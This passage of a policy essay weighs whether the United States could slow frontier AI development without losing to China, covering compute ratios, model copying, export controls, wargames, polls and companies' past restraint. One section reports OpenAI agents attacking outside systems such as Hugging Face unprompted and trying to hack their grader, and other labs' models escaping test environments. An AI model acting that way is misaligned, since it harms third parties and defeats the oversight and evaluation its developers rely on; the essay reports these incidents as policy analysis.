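| 2 | 57% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 29% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.7 |

Using 29% of its research compute, the American lab works at about half its full speed and still keeps pace with the Chinese lab. If it used only 14%, its lead would shrink, and a Chinese lab that started six months of its own work behind would catch up after about 20 months. Parrack proposes that American labs could match China's research spending, or spend twice as much and let their lead grow, and put the rest into safety and security.

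The other half of the calculation concerns the use of AI. Say China has 1 unit of compute and the United States 9. China puts half of its compute into research, and the United States matches that amount:

- China has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units left for deployment.
- The United States has 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 units left.
- 8.5 ÷ 0.5 = 17.

America could then run 17 times as much AI as China in its economy and armed forces, even if its models were no better. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. Having more AIs probably helps less in cyberwarfare than elsewhere, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw the defenders missed.

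The 17-to-1 figure treats the United States as a single lab. If four American labs each matched the Chinese effort, they would use 2 units and leave 7, a ratio of 14 to 1. Parrack also expects each lab to need only a small fraction of its compute to match that effort. This seems too optimistic if China pools its research. A lab with a tenth of American compute would have 0.9 units, and matching China's 0.5 would take more than half of that.

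Parrack adds that pacing might cost little speed in practice, since accidents and failed training runs have already cost OpenAI weeks or months.

### Weak points in the compute lead

The nine-to-one ratio is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many American chips Chinese labs use. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of compute into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. Trade records also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, which recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

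Epoch AI's smuggling estimates do not include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way in South-East Asia. The next table shows how much such errors could change Parrack's result if China still puts half its compute into research and America matches it. The smuggling row assumes that Parrack's ratio already includes the middle estimate, and the renting row is only illustrative.

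| Assumption | American compute per Chinese unit | Ratio left for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 9 | 17 to 1 |
| Epoch AI's shares since 2022 | 7.2 | 13 to 1 |
| Highest estimate of smuggling | About 6 | 11 to 1 |
| China rents as much abroad as it has at home | 4.5 | 8 to 1 |

America keeps a large advantage in every row, so errors of this size would not overturn the argument about deployment. The argument about research is less secure. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one lab to match the Americans. If the Chinese government merged labs and doubled the compute of the best one, the American lab's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75, and its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese lab's. CSIS thought China had enough chips to match the largest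 American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. It expected matching them to get harder by 2030, when a single frontier model might take millions of chips.

The ratios may also exaggerate America's advantage in running models. Much of that work depends on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's B300 does almost seven times as many calculations per second as Huawei's newest chip, but reads memory only twice as fast and probably costs about twice as much. Huawei's software is weaker, which restores some of the American advantage.

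Research also needs talented people, good data and new ideas. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts attribute Chinese labs' progress partly to their efficiency. Anthropic replies that finding more efficient methods takes a lot of compute, because researchers must run many experiments. Both claims can be true, and the square-root rule already assumes that extra compute brings diminishing returns. If talent matters more than Parrack supposes, the American lab's speed advantage is below 1.9.

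### What copying does to the argument

If American labs worked 1.9 times as fast and nobody copied anything, Chinese models would fall almost six months further behind every year. In estimates from the past few years, the gap has grown nowhere near that fast. American labs may have had a smaller advantage in compute earlier, and efficiency may account for some of the difference. Copying is the other obvious explanation.

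tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capabilities into two kinds. Some are homegrown and come from Chinese chips, talent and data. Others come from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, training material bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models as research assistants. They argue that the current gap matters less for pacing than the gap that would exist if America slowed down.

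Nobody has measured how much each kind contributes. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and in September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on those models. But the newsletter essay *America First* points out that Chinese labs have also invented methods that American labs now use. Like Gan's model, the essay raises the possibility that an American slowdown would slow China too, but it calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones.

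In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a clampdown on tactics that Chinese companies had long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the clampdown delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects to go 12 months or more between major releases, up from six, if it loses all its overseas compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, estimates that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors.

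This suggests that Chinese labs depend on American technology. But both measures came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the loss of distillation and how much from the loss of chips. The 12-month and nine-month figures are also forecasts, and a few months of delays are too little evidence to judge how well Chinese labs will adapt.

Copying weakens the case for racing because it makes a lead hard to keep. An American lab can spend billions of dollars to get three months further ahead, but Chinese labs can then recover much of the difference by distilling the new model, and can use it to speed up their own research. When this happens, faster American development makes AI more capable in both countries but does little to widen the gap between them.

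Copying weakens the case for restraint because a country that slows down relies on its lead to protect it. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model in the first week of a pause, most of a six-month lead would be gone, and the United States might not find out for some time. Distillation works more slowly but has a similar effect. An American lab that slowed its research to the pace of a Chinese rival would keep its lead only if the rival could not copy the American lab's existing models.

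However, catching up by copying is much easier than overtaking. Once a Chinese lab reached the American level, it would have nothing better to copy and would have to advance through its own research, with much less compute. If America slowed down with poor security, it would therefore probably lose its lead in models fairly quickly, but China would probably not gain a large lead soon afterwards.

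Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while China can take much of it overnight, and notes that without help, the labs are not on course to protect themselves against a state. Both points support better security whether a country races or slows down. Parrack thinks pacing would give the labs time to improve it. Stopping distillation is harder, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see its answers. Labs could keep their most capable models in-house for longer, but the public would then know less about the frontier.

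### Buying time with export controls

A country that wants to slow down can also slow its rival. If the controls really doubled the time between Moonshot's releases, and each release brought the same improvement as before, American labs could also double the time between theirs without losing ground. In one scenario in Anthropic's paper, stricter controls give America a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The paper offers no model for this scenario, but half of the lower figure would cover the six-month delay Aschenbrenner had in mind.

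The paper also cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it restricted access to American chips more tightly. In Parrack's calculation, that would leave the United States with 21 times as much compute for deployment, instead of 17. Loosening the controls could change the balance far more. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the sale would provide more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year.

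The usual objection to export controls on chips is that they push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. The Institute for Progress (IFP) replies that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, because export controls on chipmaking equipment limit its production. It also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington does. Anthropic adds that China's main programmes for chip independence began years before the controls.

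These replies are convincing for the next few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. After that the outlook is less clear, because China may have its own advanced chipmaking machines, and Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to get around the limits of its current machines. If the controls do speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, the harm to America will probably come mostly in the 2030s. That trade-off is good for someone who expects the most dangerous period of AI development before then, and worse for someone who expects it later.

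The controls may also harden the rivalry. The Cairo Review traces them partly to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything, and Chinese leaders can easily see them as an attempt to keep their country down. Using them to make room for a slowdown poses a particular problem, because Washington would be asking Beijing to trust its restraint while working to hold China back. A Chinese government that doubted American motives would have little reason to slow down in return.

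The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits it could check. But it could not take back chips once it had sold them, so it would be safer to release them in stages, or to rent out computing power it could cut off if China broke the agreement.

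## Simulation exercises and opinion surveys

A large compute lead may give the United States room to slow down, but officials would have to choose to do so, and voters would have to accept the result. No government has yet made that choice about superintelligence, but researchers have had people act out similar decisions in simulated crises, and pollsters have asked the public about the trade-off.

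### Playing out a race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about an AI race. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a tabletop game with stricter rules a year later. Some teams play governments, including those of the United States and China, and others play companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. All of them try to develop AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

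In 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, the game's facilitators saw races break out repeatedly and make the simulated world less stable. Players also kept negotiating international agreements, which the facilitators considered crucial for avoiding catastrophe, but the agreements were fragile. Hacking and sudden crises could change the course of a game. The fragile agreements are consistent with both a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma in which players sign and then cheat, so the games do not show which of the two an AI race is.

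These findings rest on structured interviews in which three lead facilitators described their experience to an independent party. They describe recurring patterns but don't measure how often those patterns occur. The results also depend on the rules of the exercise. If the designers make rushed AI projects likely to end in disaster, racing will look foolish, as it does in a formal model that assumes losing control would be very harmful.

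RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate only one government, that of the United States. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a format in which players face an acute crisis for American security that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four exercises in which players formed the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and experts about a pandemic caused by the accidental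 release of an AI-generated virus.

Serving officials have played similar games elsewhere. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with large-scale cyberattacks by criminals who used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed. In Canada, the think tank CIGI and the government's Privy Council Office held a full-day exercise in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* concluded that governments should immediately start preparing for the most challenging scenarios, which were becoming more plausible and might arrive soon.

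Exercises like these can reveal options that officials had not considered and pressures they had underestimated, but they are less useful for judging unilateral restraint. A "day after" exercise begins once the crisis has started, so the players never have to decide whether to slow down months before any emergency. When every player belongs to the same government, the organisers have to invent the rival's moves. In Intelligence Rising, one team plays China, but unless its members are Chinese officials, they are also guessing what China would do.

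Running a simulation more times would not make its results a reliable estimate of real-world probabilities, because every run would share the same assumptions. If an agreement collapsed in 30 of 40 games, that would not mean a real agreement had a 75% chance of collapsing. Players also know that they will not lose a real election or war.

### Rules, slowdowns and bans

Polls can at least reach a representative sample of the public, whose consent a democracy needs. In 2025 Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of respondents, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules,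 and 11% were unsure.

In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup did not ask people to choose between the rules and leading in AI, and many could want both.

Support for rules also persists after people hear some counterarguments. In summer 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland presented 1,202 adults with the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Many found it persuasive, but majorities in both parties still backed all five of the survey's proposals for domestic AI regulation, which Congress was considering at the time.

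However, someone who supports a safety rule may not want to stop building more powerful models, because the rule might delay a model by only a few weeks. The best-known evidence that people want to stop is an October 2025 poll by the pro-ban Future of Life Institute, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future. Roussel and colleagues write that this poll corroborated the 64% figure, but the two polls asked different questions.

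The answer also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June about temporarily banning AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe.

| Choice | For the first option | For the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
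| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. The sample came from online panels that people choose to join, so the exact percentages are less reliable than those from a random sample, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The forced choices are better evidence than this result, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters present to them.

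Polls taken after the industry's leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026 show a similar preference for moderate restraint. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 47% of respondents, given four options, said companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled from 24 to 28 September said AI was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly.

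At the end of October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence at all. Many voters may therefore oppose superintelligence while preferring a gradual approach to AI in general. Their preferences are closer to pacing than to a moratorium, at least when the question doesn't mention China.

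### When the question mentions China

Some pollsters have mentioned rival countries in their questions. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The majority was as large as Gallup's. But the pollsters did not say in the question that careful development would mean losing America's lead, so voters could choose it and assume that America would stay ahead.

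The polling firm Change Research came closer to asking about unilateral restraint in its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, which Swartz describes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might hand the lead to China, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The results of a Politico poll in September were less favourable to restraint. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

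The next table compares these with the Gallup question and two others from 2025 that did not name China. One is in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and the other is in Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*.

| Source | Cautious option | Cost or alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules | Slower development | 80% to 9% |
| Axios | Build AI slowly and get it right | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% to 23% |
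| Change Research | Strict rules | Slower innovation | 62% to 20% |
| Balara | Careful development | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Swartz | Stricter rules | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority for rules |
| Goddard | Slow down | Potentially falling behind | Split |

Simply mentioning China seems to reduce support for caution only a little. Support appears lower when pollsters tell respondents that America might fall behind, and lower still when they ask about a slowdown rather than rules. But the polls also differ in their dates, samples and answer choices. The Politico poll came out days after President Trump cited China as a reason not to slow down, which probably moved some of his voters towards his position.

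To isolate the effect, a pollster could ask half of a sample the Gallup question and the other half the same question with a warning that China would not slow down. None of these polls did that. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the closest experiment, from 2018. All respondents first read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read a short article arguing that America should stay ahead, that a race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that people should use AI for the good of humanity. Only the article about the risks of a race clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. Since everyone had read about China, the experiment tests arguments about a race and not the effect of mentioning a rival.

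Respondents to the survey saw little conflict between expanding military AI and cooperating with China. Their views on the two were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.05). More recent polls show the same pattern. In a March 2025 Change Research survey, most voters wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive, and most also wanted to slow China's AI development. Many voters would therefore probably accept pacing at home combined with export controls.

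Polls by partisan groups lean slightly the other way on China. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a plurality considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The group concluded that the Chinese threat could weaken support for restrictions, but acknowledged that only a minority favoured rapid development.

### How much voters care about the lead

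RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) presents public opinion as support for the race. Of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. But people can rate a goal as important without having to give anything up for it, and the race does worse when they rate several goals. In Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), about 80% considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

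Many voters also have a mistaken idea of who is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 36% of 3,488 adults thought China was more advanced in AI, only 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Someone who believes America is already behind may interpret a question about "falling behind" quite differently from an analyst who knows about the American lead in compute. Learning that America is ahead might make such a voter more willing to slow down, because the country could give up some of its lead without falling behind, or more anxious to protect that lead.

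### China and allied democracies

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 in each of China, the United States, Britain and Germany. They showed respondents pairs of imaginary regulations that varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. This design measures how much each feature matters to people without asking them directly. Across all seven countries, people chose a regulation 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety.

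The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China the estimate was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so the Chinese public may have a weak preference for safety or none. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, but they preferred national rules to international ones. Britons and Germans preferred international rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

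A joint slowdown by democracies would therefore start with a fairly sympathetic public in Europe. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries, also found more concern than excitement about AI. The Chinese results do little to show whether Beijing would match this restraint, because the experiment did not mention a foreign rival and Chinese citizens cannot vote out a government that ignores them.

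### Whether public support makes restraint last

A democracy that slows down has to maintain the policy through elections, which is easier if most voters want it. Limits with public support might also make an American offer more believable to Beijing, since a president who broke them would risk a backlash at home. But the rising concern that Roussel and colleagues cite makes a moratorium more likely only if it changes what governments do.

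Support for restraint could also fade if China visibly overtook America. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, found that Americans' support for AI weapons depended on whether other nations built them first. Voters who accept restraint while they feel safe may want to drop it after a frightening Chinese breakthrough. But many Americans already believe that China is ahead, and most still say that AI is moving too fast. The polls probably predict whether voters would let a government begin a slowdown better than they predict how long voters would tolerate one that seemed to be failing.

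American policy has so far not followed public opinion on the pace of AI development. In Labow's poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, but the White House refused to slow it. Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. This may do the president little political harm, because 39% trusted neither party to do a good job and the rest divided almost evenly between the two. His own voters also care more about American leadership in AI, which 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called very or extremely important in Pew's June survey. Federal politicians also keep proposing to take away states' power to regulate AI, which only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would do.

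Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that America's approach fits public preferences less well than those of the other major powers, even among Americans. RAND's survey report described public and policy as "in sync". These findings are compatible because RAND asked about the goal of leading, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked how governments should regulate. Most Americans want to be ahead of China, as their government does, but would accept slower development for safety. In the seven-country survey, people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs were less inclined than others to prioritise safety over innovation. Officials and company leaders mostly come from that group, which may partly explain why policy favours speed more than the public does.

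## What companies did when they held back

AI companies have already faced in practice the choice that people consider hypothetically in polls and exercises. Several gave up a line of business, a product launch or some training time without any promise from their competitors to do the same, so we can examine how those competitors responded.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, and in June it published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that the work might not fit its principles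 and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

Google's competitors took the business it gave up. Microsoft and Amazon kept bidding for the cloud contract, and leaders of both companies publicly defended working with the military. Palantir and other contractors took over work on Maven. The pledge cost Google some sales and did little to keep AI out of the American armed forces.

Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". By then OpenAI had lifted its general ban on military use, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies.

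The pledge had lasted more than six and a half years, perhaps because military work was a small part of Google's business. It limited one use of AI and left Google free to train the best models it could, so it is a poor test of what happens when a company slows down.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set conditions for slowing down by tying safeguards to what a model could do. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the policy required stricter protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not provide it in time, the company would pause development and release.

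Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy documents confirm this, but they also show that the old pledge had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people had thought the pledge was binding regardless of what rivals did, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

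The new version is openly conditional. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lists what it would take for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risk low, and then states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An appendix sets out how Anthropic would act in three situations involving highly capable models, meaning roughly those that could automate the work of top research teams:

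- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.
- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

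None of these examples involves a close race against a careless competitor, the source of much of the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic argues that the world would be less safe if it dropped out of such a race. That could be true, but every developer that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can make the same argument, and outsiders have no good way to test it.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the announcement. Models now passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It had hoped to use such results to persuade governments and competitors to act, but ambiguous results persuaded few people. Some of the strictest safeguards were also impossible for any company to implement alone. RAND had judged the top level on the five-level security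 scale "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also say that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into a costly pause, so the company had a reason to decide that the model had not. They came to prefer an honest conditional policy to a pause they had always thought unlikely. But they also see a loss, because a pause would have been a believable signal of serious danger, and a written report on the risks will get less attention.

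The policy provides the industry's clearest case of imitation. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done the same, and note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, since 16 companies promised governments at a May 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish such frameworks. A company also gives up much less by publishing a framework than by stopping a training run.

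Exceptions also spread. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything in return. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

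### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic held back its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that selected partners could fix their software first. Amodei wrote that summer that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding them was less clear.

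The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months, until Anthropic released one, Claude Fable 5, to the general public on 9 June. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards would pass some requests to a weaker model. So the delay gave defenders a head start and Anthropic time to build the safeguards.

Anthropic gave up revenue in those two months but kept its technical lead, because it could go on using the model and working on its successor. The restriction may also have protected that lead, since competitors had fewer chances to copy a model that the public could not query. Mythos Preview is therefore a good example of restraint in deployment, but weak evidence about whether a company can slow its research without falling behind. Anthropic's model was also ahead of the trend in hacking ability at the time. A company whose competitors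 already sold an equally capable model would have protected far fewer people by waiting.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to, and the targets had nothing to do with their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

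Anthropic and Meta had trouble similar to OpenAI's. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed that a model had got beyond its test environment.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that, as a result, it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and that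 a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI made these pauses to fix problems and did not offer them as a first step for others to match. The rest of the company kept running. On 29 September, during the second pause, it held its annual developer conference and launched a range of products, including a personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman said that day that OpenAI would postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so investors evidently did not expect an eleven-day pause to ruin the company.

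A *New York Times* investigation published during the conference, which Basu also describes, reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. If that is right, the company held back only after something had gone wrong in public. Such pauses can prevent a repeat but would come too late if the first serious accident were a catastrophe.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

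In a July letter, 1,224 employees at frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to IFP, the letter later passed 1,300 signatures. IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits.

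In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked companies to slow down now. His first reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he asked every company to act as if the incident had been its own.

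His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access of the kind its employees have. They check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments.
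3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This was a concession, because outsiders who see a company's training methods can embarrass it or leak its secrets. But evaluators do not slow AI development. The plan combines unilateral openness with conditional restraint, which resembles Osgood's scheme for reducing Cold War tension.

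Amodei also said he had not supported slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time could not act on their own or deceive people in any serious way, so studying them for longer would have taught researchers little about these dangers. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

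Altman and Musk endorsed the call to slow down, as did many in the public. The opposition came from several directions at once.

The White House and its allies objected that a slowdown would help China. Amodei answered that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead, and he wants to keep the export controls. Preserving the lead would be harder than he suggests, because by his own figures the lead in models is only about six months. An extra year or two would more than use it up unless Chinese progress also slowed or American labs had been on course to pull much further ahead. The plan therefore depends on America's compute advantage and on stopping Chinese labs from copying American models.

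Another charge is that the plan protects the leading companies. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to its own benefit. The accusation best fits the requirements for outside testing and resident evaluators, which cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, though lawmakers could exempt small developers from them. It fits a limit on the pace of progress less well, because that limit binds the leading company first and gives the others time to catch up.

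Others thought Amodei asked for too little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes mounting criticism of Anthropic from AI safety advocates who were once its closest allies. Someone who believes companies do not know how to control superintelligence has little reason to be satisfied with building it somewhat more slowly. Amodei believes careful developers can make the risk very small, so he and these critics disagree about the technology as much as about tactics.

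### Why companies cannot simply agree

Amodei remarked that some of the coordination he wants would be "legally challenging". The difficulty is antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output, without considering whether they did any good, and judge others by their overall effect on competition. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, their customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might well see this as a cut in output.

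Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition is dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled. An agreement among AI companies to slow their research would have a similar form, although they would be trying to avoid accidents, whereas the carmakers wanted to avoid costs.

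Even if prosecutors chose to leave an AI safety agreement alone, customers or smaller competitors could sue the companies for three times their own losses, and a later administration might take a different view.

A company that pauses alone has made no agreement with its competitors, so it faces little risk under antitrust law. The risk is less clear if the company announces that it will resume unless its competitors also pause, because the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes treated a public invitation to collude as an offence. That uncertainty applies to the conditional pause that Irving defends. Stopping without conditions carries the least legal risk, but companies consider it the most dangerous kind of restraint for themselves.

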